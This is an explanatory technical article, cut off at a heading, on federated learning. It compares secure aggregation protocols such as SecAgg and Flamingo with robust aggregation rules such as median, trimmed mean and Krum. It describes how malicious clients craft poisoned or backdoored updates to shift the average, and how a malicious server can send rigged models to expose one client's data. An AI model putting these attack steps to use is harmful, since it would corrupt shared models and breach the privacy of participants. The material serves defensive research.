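# Secure aggregation and robust aggregation in federated learning: voting, bucketing and other limits on malicious updates

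## How federated learning combines updates, and how one client can corrupt the model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without collecting the data in one place. Each party (a client) trains the model on its own data and sends only the change to the model to a central server, which combines the changes from many clients. The name comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a Google paper whose motivating example was phones, where the text people type and the photos they take are useful for training but too private to upload. By 2019, Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it in its QuickType keyboard and in the software that recognises "Hey Siri", according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*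 (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

Two kinds of defence apply when the server combines the clients' contributions. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the contributions without revealing any individual one. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule whose result a few bad contributions cannot move far from the honest ones. The two defences address different threats, and each makes the other harder to use.

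### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its weights. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, and the gradient of the loss is a vector, with one entry per weight, that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training means computing a gradient, moving the weights a small step the opposite way, and doing this many thousands of times. In federated learning the server and the clients share that work. Avent and colleagues break a typical round into five steps:

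1. The server selects some clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current weights and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update.
4. The server collects the combined updates, and may drop slow clients once enough others have reported.
5. The server applies the result to the model, and the next round begins.

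The update is whatever vector the client sends in that round. In the simplest version it is a gradient. Suppose client k holds m_k of the M training examples and computes the average gradient g_k over them. The server then sets

w ← w − η · Σ_k (m_k / M) · g_k

where w stands for the weights and η, the learning rate, fixes the length of the step. If every client takes part, this weighted average equals the gradient over all the data pooled together, so the server takes the same step it would have taken with the data in its own hands.

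Communication is the slow part of federated learning on phones. McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 1 MB per second or less, so they proposed that each client take many training steps locally before it reports. The server then averages the clients' new weights, and each client's update is in effect the change in its weights since the start of the round. This method, called Federated Averaging, cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments, but it no longer exactly matches training on pooled data. When they trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting points and averaged the weights, the resulting model performed badly. Averaging worked well when the two models shared a starting point, as clients do in each federated round because they all begin from the weights the server has just sent.

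The server averages the clients' updates, whether they are gradients or changes in weights. This simple operation is convenient because, as Avent and colleagues point out, researchers can develop compression, privacy protection or secure computation for sums and means alone, then combine them with any training algorithm that uses the updates only through a sum or a mean.

### Phones, institutions and unlike data

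Federated learning has two common settings, which differ enough to change what an attacker can do. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues give orders of magnitude: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 of them per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of the clients in a round are expected to drop out. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are 2 to 100 institutions, such as hospitals or banks, which are almost always available and usually take part in every round.

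The clients' data also differ. A phone holds one person's messages, and some people write far more than others. Real clients therefore rarely fit the convenient theoretical assumption that their data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning every client's examples come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, each client's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the overall gradient, and honest updates differ only because of random sampling, so larger samples make them more alike.

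Heterogeneity is the name for the differences between honest clients' gradients that come from differences in their data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measure it with a number ζ². If ∇f_i is honest client i's gradient over its whole data distribution and ∇f is the average of these gradients over all honest clients, they assume that

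average over honest i of ‖∇f_i − ∇f‖² ≤ ζ²

at every setting of the weights. Larger samples do nothing to reduce ζ². It matters for security because a malicious update can hide within the natural spread of the honest ones, and because an honest client with unusual data can look very much like an attacker.

### A server that pries and clients that sabotage

A client's update can reveal its raw data even if that data never leaves the client. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose input is a list of which words occur in a text, where the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user has typed. An update that sums many gradients of a dense neural network is harder to attack, they note, but attacks remain possible. *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a secure aggregation protocol, assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the procedure but inspects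 each update for what it can infer about the data behind it. Secure aggregation defends against this threat. In the best-known version, clients add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel in the sum.

The other threat comes from the clients. They receive the model and choose what to send back, and the server cannot check their data or watch them train. A malicious client can therefore harm the model and everyone who uses it.

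A defence against one of these threats does not protect against the other, because masking an update leaves it just as harmful and a robust rule still lets the server read what it receives. The two research traditions also start from opposite assumptions about whom to trust. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) assume a reliable server in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, an early paper on robust rules, and González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) still describe the server as trusted in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing such rules. The original secure aggregation protocol for federated learning is designed mainly to guard against the server. It addresses clients chiefly because they may also try to read others' updates, or may drop out partway through.

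*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) uses separate names for adversaries who attack the confidentiality of the updates, the integrity of the sum, and the model. The distinction is useful because a protocol can hide every update and prove that the sum is correct, yet still include a poisoned update in that sum.

### What a malicious client can do

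The usual model has n clients, of which a fraction δ = f/n are malicious. In Karimireddy and colleagues' version, the same f clients are malicious throughout training. They may send any vector, collude, and know the state of every other client. Blanchard and colleagues also allow them to know the server's rule for combining updates. The papers call such clients "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for machines that fail in arbitrary ways, so the model also covers accidents. González and colleagues list hardware and software faults and corrupted data alongside malicious intent.

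Someone who has taken over a few phones will not normally see what every other phone is sending. Assuming an all-knowing attacker is deliberately pessimistic, since a rule that holds against that attacker also holds against a weaker one. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) considers a more limited attacker, such as one who has infected some phones with malware. This attacker controls the data and training procedure on the infected phones, can alter the resulting weights before submitting them, and can change tactics from round to round, but does not control the server's aggregation or the honest clients' training.

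An attacker can tamper with a client's training data or with the update it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples, for instance by switching their labels, and the client's software then trains as normal. In model poisoning, also called model update poisoning, the client sends a vector that the attacker has chosen. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, because data poisoning also reaches the server as an altered update. A defence that tolerates arbitrary updates therefore also covers poisoned data.

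Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the gap between direct manipulation and data poisoning on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. To make the model give the attacker's chosen completion half the time, they needed 8 compromised participants with direct manipulation and 400 with data poisoning, a 50-fold difference, though for a single task and a single method of attack. Data poisoning may make up some of this difference because, as Avent and colleagues suggest, many more clients might be able to do it, especially among phones, where an attacker may be able to influence the data without controlling the software.

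Attackers also have different goals. Some want to cause general damage, by lowering the model's accuracy or preventing training from converging. Others want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and gets everything else right. Ordinary accuracy tests will probably miss a backdoor, since the attacker has every reason to keep the model accurate on other inputs. Avent and colleagues also report that defences built against general damage often fail against backdoors. Most aggregation rules described as "robust" have guarantees that concern general damage, so the label does not imply resistance to backdoors.

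How often an attacker can send updates depends on the setting. One phone among hundreds of millions may never be selected a second time, while a malicious hospital in a consortium of ten takes part in every round. Avent and colleagues therefore think that a single malicious client may hardly matter among phones but could matter enormously among institutions. If the server takes a plain average, however, even one malicious update can do a great deal of damage to the model.

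### Why the plain average fails

Take ten clients and a model with only one weight, so that each update is a single number. Nine honest clients send

0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2

which add up to 9. If the tenth client also sent 1, the average would be 1. Suppose instead that the tenth client is malicious and wants the average to be −5. The ten numbers must then add up to −50, so it sends −50 − 9 = −59, and the server computes −5. If the numbers are gradients, the weight ought to have gone down by η and instead goes up by 5η, in the wrong direction and five times as far.

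There is nothing special about −5. For any target U the malicious client sends 10U − 9. Real updates have millions of entries, but averaging treats each entry separately, so the attacker can do the same sum for every one of them. Blanchard and colleagues prove the general statement. Let the server compute any weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ of the clients' vectors, with no weight equal to zero. If client n sends

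Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

then the result is exactly U. Giving clients different weights according to how much data they hold is therefore no protection. Giving the malicious client a weight of zero would work, but the server would have to know which client that is. The failure does not depend on sending gradients either: *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) notes the same weakness where the server averages the clients' model parameters.

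The attacker needs to know what the other clients are sending only to make the formula hit the target average exactly. Suppose the attacker wants an average of −5, guesses that the nine honest clients will each send about 1, and sends −59. If the honest values actually add up to 9.5, the average is −4.95, which is close enough for most purposes. Adding more clients does little to prevent this, because the plain average sets no limit on the size of the value a client can send. If 999 of 1,000 clients send 1, the malicious client can still bring the average to −5 by sending −5,999.

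### What the server needs to see

The −59 is easy to spot among the ten numbers. The server could discard it, take the median of the ten, or first shrink any update that exceeds a maximum length. All three methods need the individual values, but under secure aggregation the server receives only the total, −50. It cannot distinguish this case from one in which ten honest clients each sent −5.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can neither detect an anomalous update nor trace it to the client that sent it. They do not think that letting the server see individual updates would be enough to stop the attack, since an attacker can train the malicious model to look ordinary to the detector. Secure aggregation was designed to compute sums, and Avent and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was not clear in general which robust rules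 a server could compute under it. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) still calls it unclear whether rules such as the median fit the existing protocols.

*Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) states the requirement a little more loosely, saying that robust rules need the individual updates or statistics about them. A server might therefore be able to apply a robust rule by learning a few well-chosen statistics without learning the updates themselves. In their standard forms, though, the two defences conflict, because secure aggregation protects against a prying server by hiding the individual updates that robust aggregation must compare to protect against malicious clients.

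## How secure aggregation hides each update

### Recovering training data from one update

A server that receives a client's gradient can often reconstruct the data behind it through gradient inversion. The server already has the model on which the client computed the gradient, so it can invent some data and compute the gradient that this data would have produced. It then keeps adjusting the invented data until its gradient is as close as possible to the real one, usually with a penalty for implausible data.

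Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, tried this on image classifiers. They ran a published inversion method on the gradient that one client had computed from a batch of training images, and reconstructed images from two datasets. The method worked even though they ignored the small part of the gradient that belonged to the last layer's bias term. They give example pictures but no success rate, so their evidence shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

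The server needs only the sum of the gradients for training, not any individual gradient. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the protocol usually called SecAgg, which most later work builds on. It was designed for phones, which can contact one another only through the server. The protocol had to keep working when phones dropped out and use at most about twice the communication of sending the updates without protection.

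### Masks that cancel in the sum

Every pair of clients agrees on a random vector, called a mask, that is the same length as the update and unknown to the server. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its update, and the other client subtracts it. When the server adds up everything it receives, the masks cancel and only the sum of the updates remains.

The arithmetic is modulo a number R, so totals wrap around to 0 when they reach R, as hours do on a clock. Clients therefore round their updates to whole numbers first. *DisAgg* reports that this rounding barely reduces accuracy if the numbers can take at least 2³² values.

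In an example with three clients, each update has one entry and R = 100. The inputs are 12, 30 and 7. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 45, clients 1 and 3 share 80, and clients 2 and 3 share 19.

| Client | Input | Masks | Result | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +45 +80 | 137 | 37 |
| 2 | 30 | −45 +19 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | −80 −19 | −92 | 8 |

The server adds 37, 4 and 8 and gets 49, which is 12 + 30 + 7. It learns only this total from the three messages. If the inputs had been 0, 0 and 49 and the masks 10, 27 and 14, the server would have received the same 37, 4 and 8. Every other set of inputs that adds up to 49 also has masks that would produce these messages. Because the clients draw the masks uniformly at random, the messages are equally likely under all of these sets.

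If every pair of clients exchanged a mask as long as the update, the traffic would overload a phone's connection. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair instead agrees on a short seed, and both clients expand it into the full mask with a pseudorandom generator, a function whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. The pair obtains the seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Client i picks a secret number aᵢ and publishes g^aᵢ, where g is a public element of a suitable mathematical group. Client j does the same with aⱼ. Each client raises the other's public value to the power of its own secret number, so both get g^(aᵢaⱼ), which they hash into a seed. The server relays the public values, but computing g^(aᵢaⱼ) from them is believed to be infeasible.

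### Dropouts, and why each client needs a second mask

Suppose client 3 loses its connection after the three clients have agreed on their masks. The server adds 37 and 4 to get 41, but the other two clients' inputs add up to 42. The difference comes from the masks 80 and 19, which client 3 never subtracted.

Bonawitz and colleagues use secret sharing to let the server recover a missing client's masks even if some other clients also drop out. The server could instead ask clients 1 and 2 for the seeds they share with client 3, but one of them might drop out before answering. The server would then have to recover that client's masks too, in the worst case for as many rounds as there are clients. Secret sharing splits a value into pieces so that any t of them recover it and fewer than t reveal nothing. In Shamir's scheme the pieces are points on a curve, and the secret is the height at which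 the curve crosses the vertical axis. For t = 2 the curve is a straight line, so two points determine the crossing, while one point leaves every crossing possible. Before anyone sends an update, each client splits its Diffie–Hellman secret in this way among the others. If client 3 then drops out, any t remaining clients can give the server their pieces. The server rebuilds client 3's secret, derives the masks 80 and 19, and computes 41 − 99 = −58, which is 42 modulo 100.

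This repair can leak a client's input. A client that seems to have dropped out may only be slow, as *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) also points out. If client 3's message, 8, arrives after the server has recovered its masks, the server can compute 8 + 99 = 107 and read off the input, 7. A dishonest server can cause the same leak by falsely claiming that client 3 has dropped out.

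Each client therefore adds a second mask, the self-mask, which it generates from its own seed bᵢ and no other client has. With a self-mask of 50, client 3 would have sent 58, and a server that removed the pair masks would be left with 57 and learn nothing about the 7. The client also splits bᵢ among the other clients. Honest clients never hand over pieces of both secrets for the same client, so the server must request either the Diffie–Hellman secret, if the client has dropped out, or the self-mask seed, if its update has arrived.

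The full message that client i sends is

yᵢ = xᵢ + PRG(bᵢ) + Σ_{j>i} PRG(sᵢⱼ) − Σ_{j<i} PRG(sᵢⱼ)  (mod R)

where xᵢ is the update, PRG is the pseudorandom generator and sᵢⱼ is the seed that clients i and j share. The protocol runs as follows:

1. Each client creates two Diffie–Hellman key pairs, one for masks and one for encrypting messages to other clients, and the server passes the public keys on.
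2. Each client splits its mask key and its self-mask seed into pieces, encrypts one piece of each for every other client, and sends them through the server.
3. Each client sends its masked update yᵢ. After a time limit, the server lists the clients whose updates have arrived.
4. If the clients do not trust the server to follow the protocol, each signs the list it has received, and the server must show every client at least t signatures on the same list.
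5. The clients send the server the pieces of the self-mask seeds of everyone on the list and of the mask keys of everyone who has dropped out. The server rebuilds these secrets, regenerates the remaining masks and subtracts them from the total.

### What the protocol guarantees and what it leaves out

Secure aggregation guarantees that a server colluding with some of the clients learns nothing about the other clients' updates except what follows from their sum. Bonawitz and colleagues prove this by simulation. They describe a program that is given only the sum and the colluding clients' inputs, yet produces messages that no feasible computation can tell from the real ones. To show this, they alter the real protocol in small steps, replacing the agreed keys with random ones, the colluders' pieces of secrets with pieces of zero, and the generator's output with truly random vectors. An attacker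 who could notice any of these changes would have broken key agreement, secret sharing, the encryption or the generator. After the last step, the masked updates are random vectors with the right total, as in the example with 0, 0 and 49.

The protocol withstands a dishonest server colluding with c of the n clients if the threshold t satisfies 2t > n + c. To obtain both secrets of one client, the server would need t signatures on each of two different lists, or 2t in total. Each honest client signs only one list, but colluding clients can sign both, so at most (n − c) + 2c = n + c signatures exist. With 300 clients and t = 201, the protocol withstands a server colluding with 99 clients, tolerates 99 dropouts, and guarantees that the sum covers at least 102 clients outside the coalition. Clients who collude without the server learn nothing about the others at any threshold.

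This works only if clients can verify one another's identities, for example through an independent registry of public keys. Otherwise the server could fake every other participant in the round, collect all the pieces of one real client's secrets and unmask its update.

Secure aggregation does not guarantee that clients enter valid inputs. If client 3 enters 90 instead of 7, it sends 90 − 99 = −9, or 91 modulo 100. The server adds 37, 4 and 91 to get 132, which wraps round to 32. If honest inputs lie between 0 and 33, a modulus of 100 is just large enough for the sum of three, and 90 is far out of range. But honest inputs could also total 32, so the server cannot tell that anything is wrong. Bonawitz and colleagues expect a server to notice an absurd total and repeat the round with other clients, but not to notice a client that doubles its real values. In 2017 they judged that proving each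 input is in range would take too many resources, since even one proof would have needed more than the whole protocol.

A correct output is not guaranteed either. A malicious client can send malformed messages that stop the server from obtaining any sum. A malicious server can announce any total it likes, as Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributed HDMM* for single-server protocols in general. They consider this tolerable in many deployments because a company collecting statistics for its own use wants them to be right. That is a reason to expect the server to report the result honestly, but it doesn't apply to the clients.

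### What it costs

For updates with about a million 16-bit entries and 1,024 clients, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. The ratio rises to 3.62 with 16,384 clients, because each client exchanges keys and pieces of secrets with all the others. It falls to 1.98 if the updates are 16 times as long, since the keys and pieces then make up a smaller share of the data. The masked update is still much larger than the original, because each entry needs room for the sum of all the clients' values. Each entry takes 26 bits instead of 16 with 1,024 clients, and 30 bits with 16,384.

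Their prototype, with updates of 100,000 entries, needed 1.7 seconds of computation on each of 1,000 clients when nobody dropped out. The server's work depended heavily on dropouts:

| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

The server regenerates one self-mask for each client that stays and, for each client that drops out, one mask per surviving client. If 300 of 1,000 clients drop out, the server must regenerate 300 × 700 = 210,000 masks for the dropouts alone, each as long as the update. These timings exclude network delays and the signatures that protect against a dishonest server. In a separate run between distant data centres, with 1,000 clients and fewer than 1% dropping out, a complete sum took 28 seconds and required 1.15 MB of communication per client.

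### Cheaper protocols

The most direct way to reduce the work is to have each client share masks with only a few others. SecAgg+ (Bell and colleagues, 2020) does this by arranging the clients in a sparse random graph, where each exchanges masks and pieces of secrets only with its neighbours. According to *DisAgg*, the server's communication and checking then grow in proportion to N log N instead of N², where N is the number of clients. The confidentiality guarantee is somewhat weaker. In *Flamingo*, Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) calculate that with 5,000 clients, a fifth of them malicious and another fifth dropping out, a dishonest server could learn separate sums for two subsets of the clients instead of one sum for all.

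*LightSecAgg* (2021) reduces the server's work, which dropouts increase in the original protocol, SecAgg. In its experiments, training ran 8.5 to 12.7 times faster than with SecAgg and 2.9 to 4.4 times faster than with SecAgg+. It also supports asynchronous training, which the two earlier protocols do not.

Each of the three protocols computes one sum at a time, and training needs hundreds or thousands. SecAgg+ has to repeat its whole setup for each sum, because reusing the seeds would endanger privacy. Flamingo, by Ma and colleagues, sets up the secrets once and derives fresh masks from them in every round. Ordinary clients send one message per round and can then leave, while a small, randomly chosen set of clients called decryptors helps the server remove the masks. The system works as long as fewer than a third of the decryptors are malicious or drop out. Including setup, Flamingo was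 three times as fast as SecAgg+ over ten sums. Training a network on handwritten characters took about 40 minutes with Flamingo and roughly 3.5 hours with SecAgg+, with the same accuracy.

The protocols from 2025 and 2026 shift more of the work to helpers. *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) places a few intermediate servers, which cloud companies might run, between the clients and the main server. Clients no longer exchange secrets with one another, and they can join in any round, whereas Flamingo requires the participants to be known before training starts.

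*DisAgg* (2026) does not use masks. Each client splits its update into pieces and sends one to each member of a randomly chosen committee of clients. Each member adds up the pieces it receives, which gives a piece of the total, and the server rebuilds the total from these sums. The paper reports a 4.6-fold speed-up over OPA, the fastest earlier protocol it considers, for 100,000 clients and updates of 100,000 entries. It estimates the communication part of such timings from assumed 5G speeds. Committee members also have to download much more data than in OPA. In the largest case, with a million clients and a million entries, the fastest setting would have each member download over 12 GB per round, against about 32 MB in OPA. A larger committee reduces this to 269 MB and keeps a threefold speed advantage, but that is still a large download for a phone.

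These speed-ups come from different test set-ups, so multiplying them would be misleading. The trust assumptions also differ. In *DisAgg*, the committee holds pieces of the updates themselves, and too many dishonest members could reveal those updates.

Institutions can use other methods because there are few of them and they are nearly always online. In *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), each institution encrypts its update under its own key, the server adds the updates without decrypting them, and the institutions decrypt the result together, so the server need not see even the sum. The security proof covers participants who follow the protocol but try to learn others' updates, including a server that colludes with all but one of the institutions.

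Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, adapt SecAgg+ to simulated consortia of 10, 40 and 70 hospitals that train on brain-wave recordings. They also address the lack of a guarantee that the output is correct. An independent notary publishes a random vector, and each hospital multiplies it entry by entry with its update, adds up the products and sends the sum to the notary. The notary adds these sums together, and the hospitals check that the same calculation on the server's total gives the same result. This catches a server that reports a false total for the clients it claims to have included. It does not detect a false update, because the number a malicious hospital sends will match that update. Rajabi and Toorani state that they do not claim protection against poisoning or backdoors, and Ma and colleagues put malicious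 inputs outside the scope of Flamingo.

### A server that sends clients different models

The confidentiality proof takes the clients' updates as given. But in federated learning, each update depends on the model the server has just sent, so the server can partly control the inputs to the sum. Pasquini and colleagues use this control to isolate one client's update without breaking the cryptography.

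In their first attack, the server sends the real model to the target and a disabled model to everyone else. Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the server sets a ReLU layer's weights to zero and its biases to zero or below, the layer outputs zero for every input. Small changes to the weights then don't change the output, so the gradient is zero whatever data the client holds. In the three-client example, clients 2 and 3 would follow the protocol and send masked updates of 0. The masks would cancel, and the server would obtain 12 + 0 + 0, which is client 1's update. The attack works however many other clients take part. If clients send weights after several local training steps instead of gradients, the others return the disabled model unchanged, and the server subtracts one copy of it from the total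 for each of them.

The untargeted clients can notice that all their gradients are zero. If they withdraw, too few participants remain for the server to remove the target's masks. The second attack is much harder to notice. The server trains the target's copy of the model so that a few weights receive a non-zero gradient only if the target's data include a particular example. It disables only those weights in everyone else's copy. Pasquini and colleagues needed two weights in the image classifier ResNet20, about 0.0007% of the total. They tested the attack on three image datasets, using six pairings of client data with the attacker's own sample images. The server could tell whether a chosen image was in the target's batch with about 99% accuracy for batches of up to 128 images, and over 96% in the worst case. All its errors were false alarms, which similar-looking images tended to cause.

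Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation adds no security against a malicious server. The attacks confirm this for the protocols as deployed, where clients don't check the models they receive. The attacks don't affect the guarantee against a server that follows the protocol and only tries to learn individual updates from the data it receives, and there are ways to stop a server from sending different models to different clients.

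One remedy that Pasquini and colleagues propose is for clients to exchange signed copies or short fingerprints of the model they have received and to stop if any differ. This adds a round of communication unless the exchange can share a round with the protocol's setup. Their other remedy needs no extra round, because clients derive each mask from both the shared seed and the model. If clients 1 and 2 hold the same model, both compute 45, which client 1 adds and client 2 subtracts, so the masks cancel. If their models differ, client 2 subtracts an unrelated number instead, say 71, and the random difference spoils the total. Both remedies need verified public keys. They also rule out training in which clients work from different versions of the model by design, such as the asynchronous training that *LightSecAgg* supports.

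*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey, still lists the attack and recommends checking that all clients have the same model. Sultan and colleagues build such a check into their protocol. Each client sends the intermediate servers a keyed fingerprint of its model. The check works if at least one of these servers and at least two clients are honest.

### What the sum itself reveals

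Even when every client has the same model, the server learns the sum of their updates, which can reveal something about their data. In the keyboard example of Bonawitz and colleagues, the server may learn that at least one person in the round typed a certain word, but not who. A malicious server can look for a particular image by sending every client the same rigged model, with a detector for that image built in. If the gradient on the detector's weights is non-zero, someone in the round has the image. Checking that the clients' models match will not detect this attack.

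Secure aggregation protects a client by mixing its update with others and hiding which contribution came from whom. Both protections weaken as the number of unknown contributions falls. If clients 1 and 2 in the example collude with the server, it can subtract their inputs, 12 and 30, from the sum of 49 to get client 3's input, 7. The server can also recover inputs gradually if it sees sums over many different groupings of the same clients. The protocol guarantees a minimum number of clients in each sum but doesn't limit how much a sum of that size reveals.

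Such a limit requires noise. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard under which adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result, and systems meet it by adding random numbers of a suitable size. A malicious server would skip this step, so the clients have to add the noise themselves before masking. Sedimo and colleagues do this for census-style statistics. Each client adds a small amount of noise, and only the total carries the full amount. This disturbs the result much less than if every client added enough to protect itself alone. Their system handled thousands of simulated clients in under a minute, though on a task far simpler than training a neural network.

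Colluding clients can leave out their share of the noise, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods that combine cryptography with differential privacy, notes that the shares of clients that drop out are lost too, so the remaining clients must add extra. Pasquini and colleagues warn that noise considerably reduces accuracy in federated learning. Noise also doesn't fully prevent their attack, because if the server has suppressed every update except the target's, any information it can still recover from the noisy result is about the target.

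## What makes an aggregation rule robust

A robust aggregation rule must produce a result close to the average of the honest updates without knowing which updates are honest. Comparing rules first requires defining how close the result must be.

### One number for robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use a single number, the robustness coefficient κ. The n clients send the vectors x₁, …, xₙ, and S is the set of the n − f honest clients, whose vectors have the average x̄_S. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

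‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

for every choice of vectors and every set S of n − f clients. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average. The right side is κ times the variance of the honest updates. If all honest clients send the same vector, the variance is zero and the rule must return exactly that vector. The more they disagree, the further the output may stray.

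The bound has to hold for every set S because the server cannot tell which clients are honest, so no rule works once half the clients are malicious. Suppose f = 5 and, of ten clients, five send 0 and five send 1. Either group could be the honest one. The rule would have to output 0 if the first group is honest and 1 if the second is, but it receives the same ten numbers in both cases.

A similar argument shows that κ cannot be zero even with a large honest majority. Let eight clients send 0 and two send 1, with f = 2. The eight may be the honest ones, so the rule must output 0. But the honest clients may also be the two that sent 1 and six of those that sent 0. Their average is then 0.25 and their variance 0.1875, while the squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625, a third of the variance. Allouah and colleagues prove in general that

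κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

for any rule. With ten clients the bound is 1/8 for one malicious client, 1/3 for two and 2 for four.

They also show how κ affects training. If honest clients compute gradients on all their data and the server applies a robust rule for T rounds with a suitable step size, it finds weights w at which

‖∇ℓ(w)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (ℓ(w₀) − ℓ*)/T

Here ℓ is the average loss of the honest clients, w₀ the starting weights and ℓ* the lowest possible loss. L limits how fast the gradient can change between nearby points, and G², like ζ² earlier, is an upper limit on heterogeneity. The second term shrinks as training continues, but the first remains unless G is zero, meaning that all honest clients have the same gradient. Even clients with identical data rarely send identical updates, because in practice each computes its gradient on a small random batch of examples.

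### Five rules

The coordinate-wise median treats each entry of the vectors separately:

F(x₁, …, xₙ)ⱼ = median of the j-th entries of x₁, …, xₙ

If n is even, a common convention is to average the two middle values. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works entry by entry. It sorts the n values, drops the f smallest and the f largest, and averages the rest:

F(x₁, …, xₙ)ⱼ = (1/(n − 2f)) · Σ_{k=f+1}^{n−f} (k-th smallest of the j-th entries)

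The geometric median works on whole vectors. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = the y that minimises Σᵢ ‖y − xᵢ‖

When each update has only one entry, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median. When updates have more entries, there is generally no direct formula for it, so the server approximates it step by step.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, outputs one of the updates unchanged. It looks for the update whose neighbours lie closest to it:

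F(x₁, …, xₙ) = the xₖ that minimises Σ_{i∈N(k)} ‖xₖ − xᵢ‖²

In the version that Allouah and colleagues analyse, N(k) contains the n − f updates nearest to xₖ, including xₖ itself. The original version uses slightly fewer neighbours.

Centred clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. The server starts from a reference vector v, normally the result of the previous round, and computes

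v ← v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Centered clipping subtracts a reference point v from each update, shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ, and adds the average of the differences to v. Each of the n clients can therefore move the result by at most τ/n. The server can repeat the step from the new v, but Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass was often enough.

The costs below are for n updates with d entries each and leave out constant factors.

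| Rule | Computation | What the server must know or choose |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | d·n | nothing |
| Trimmed mean | d·n·log n | f |
| Geometric median | d·n + d/ε² | the accuracy ε of the approximation |
| Krum | d·n² | f |
| Centred clipping | d·n per pass | the reference v and the radius τ |

Krum is slow with many clients because it compares every pair of updates. The formulas for the medians do not include f, the number of malicious clients, but their guarantee still requires a majority of clients to be honest.

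### Ten updates, two of them malicious

Eight honest clients send the numbers

0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2

with an average of 1.0 and a variance of 0.015. Two malicious clients each send −29, which brings the plain average down to −5.

The fifth and sixth of the ten sorted numbers are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. The trimmed mean drops both −29s along with 1.1 and 1.2, and the remaining six numbers add up to 5.7, so their average is also 0.95. For Krum, the eight nearest neighbours of any honest number, counting itself, are the eight honest numbers. The squared distances add up to 0.12 for 1.0, 0.20 for 0.9 or 1.1, and 0.44 for 0.8 or 1.2, but over 5,000 for −29. Krum outputs 1.0, which has the smallest total and equals the honest average.

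The malicious clients can have more effect by sending less extreme values. If both send 0.8, the median is still 0.95, and the trimmed mean drops two 0.8s, leaving the same six numbers as before. But three copies of 0.8 now lie close to 0.9, which lowers the total for 0.9 to 0.09. This is below the 0.12 for 1.0, so Krum's output changes to 0.9.

| Rule | Both send −29 | Both send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
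| Plain average | −5 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Centred clipping, v = 1.1, τ = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

An extreme value doesn't help an attacker against the median or the trimmed mean, and against Krum it is less effective than a value that an honest client sent. The plain average is as accurate as any of the robust rules in the second column, and it fails only when a client sends a large value.

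### The κ of each rule

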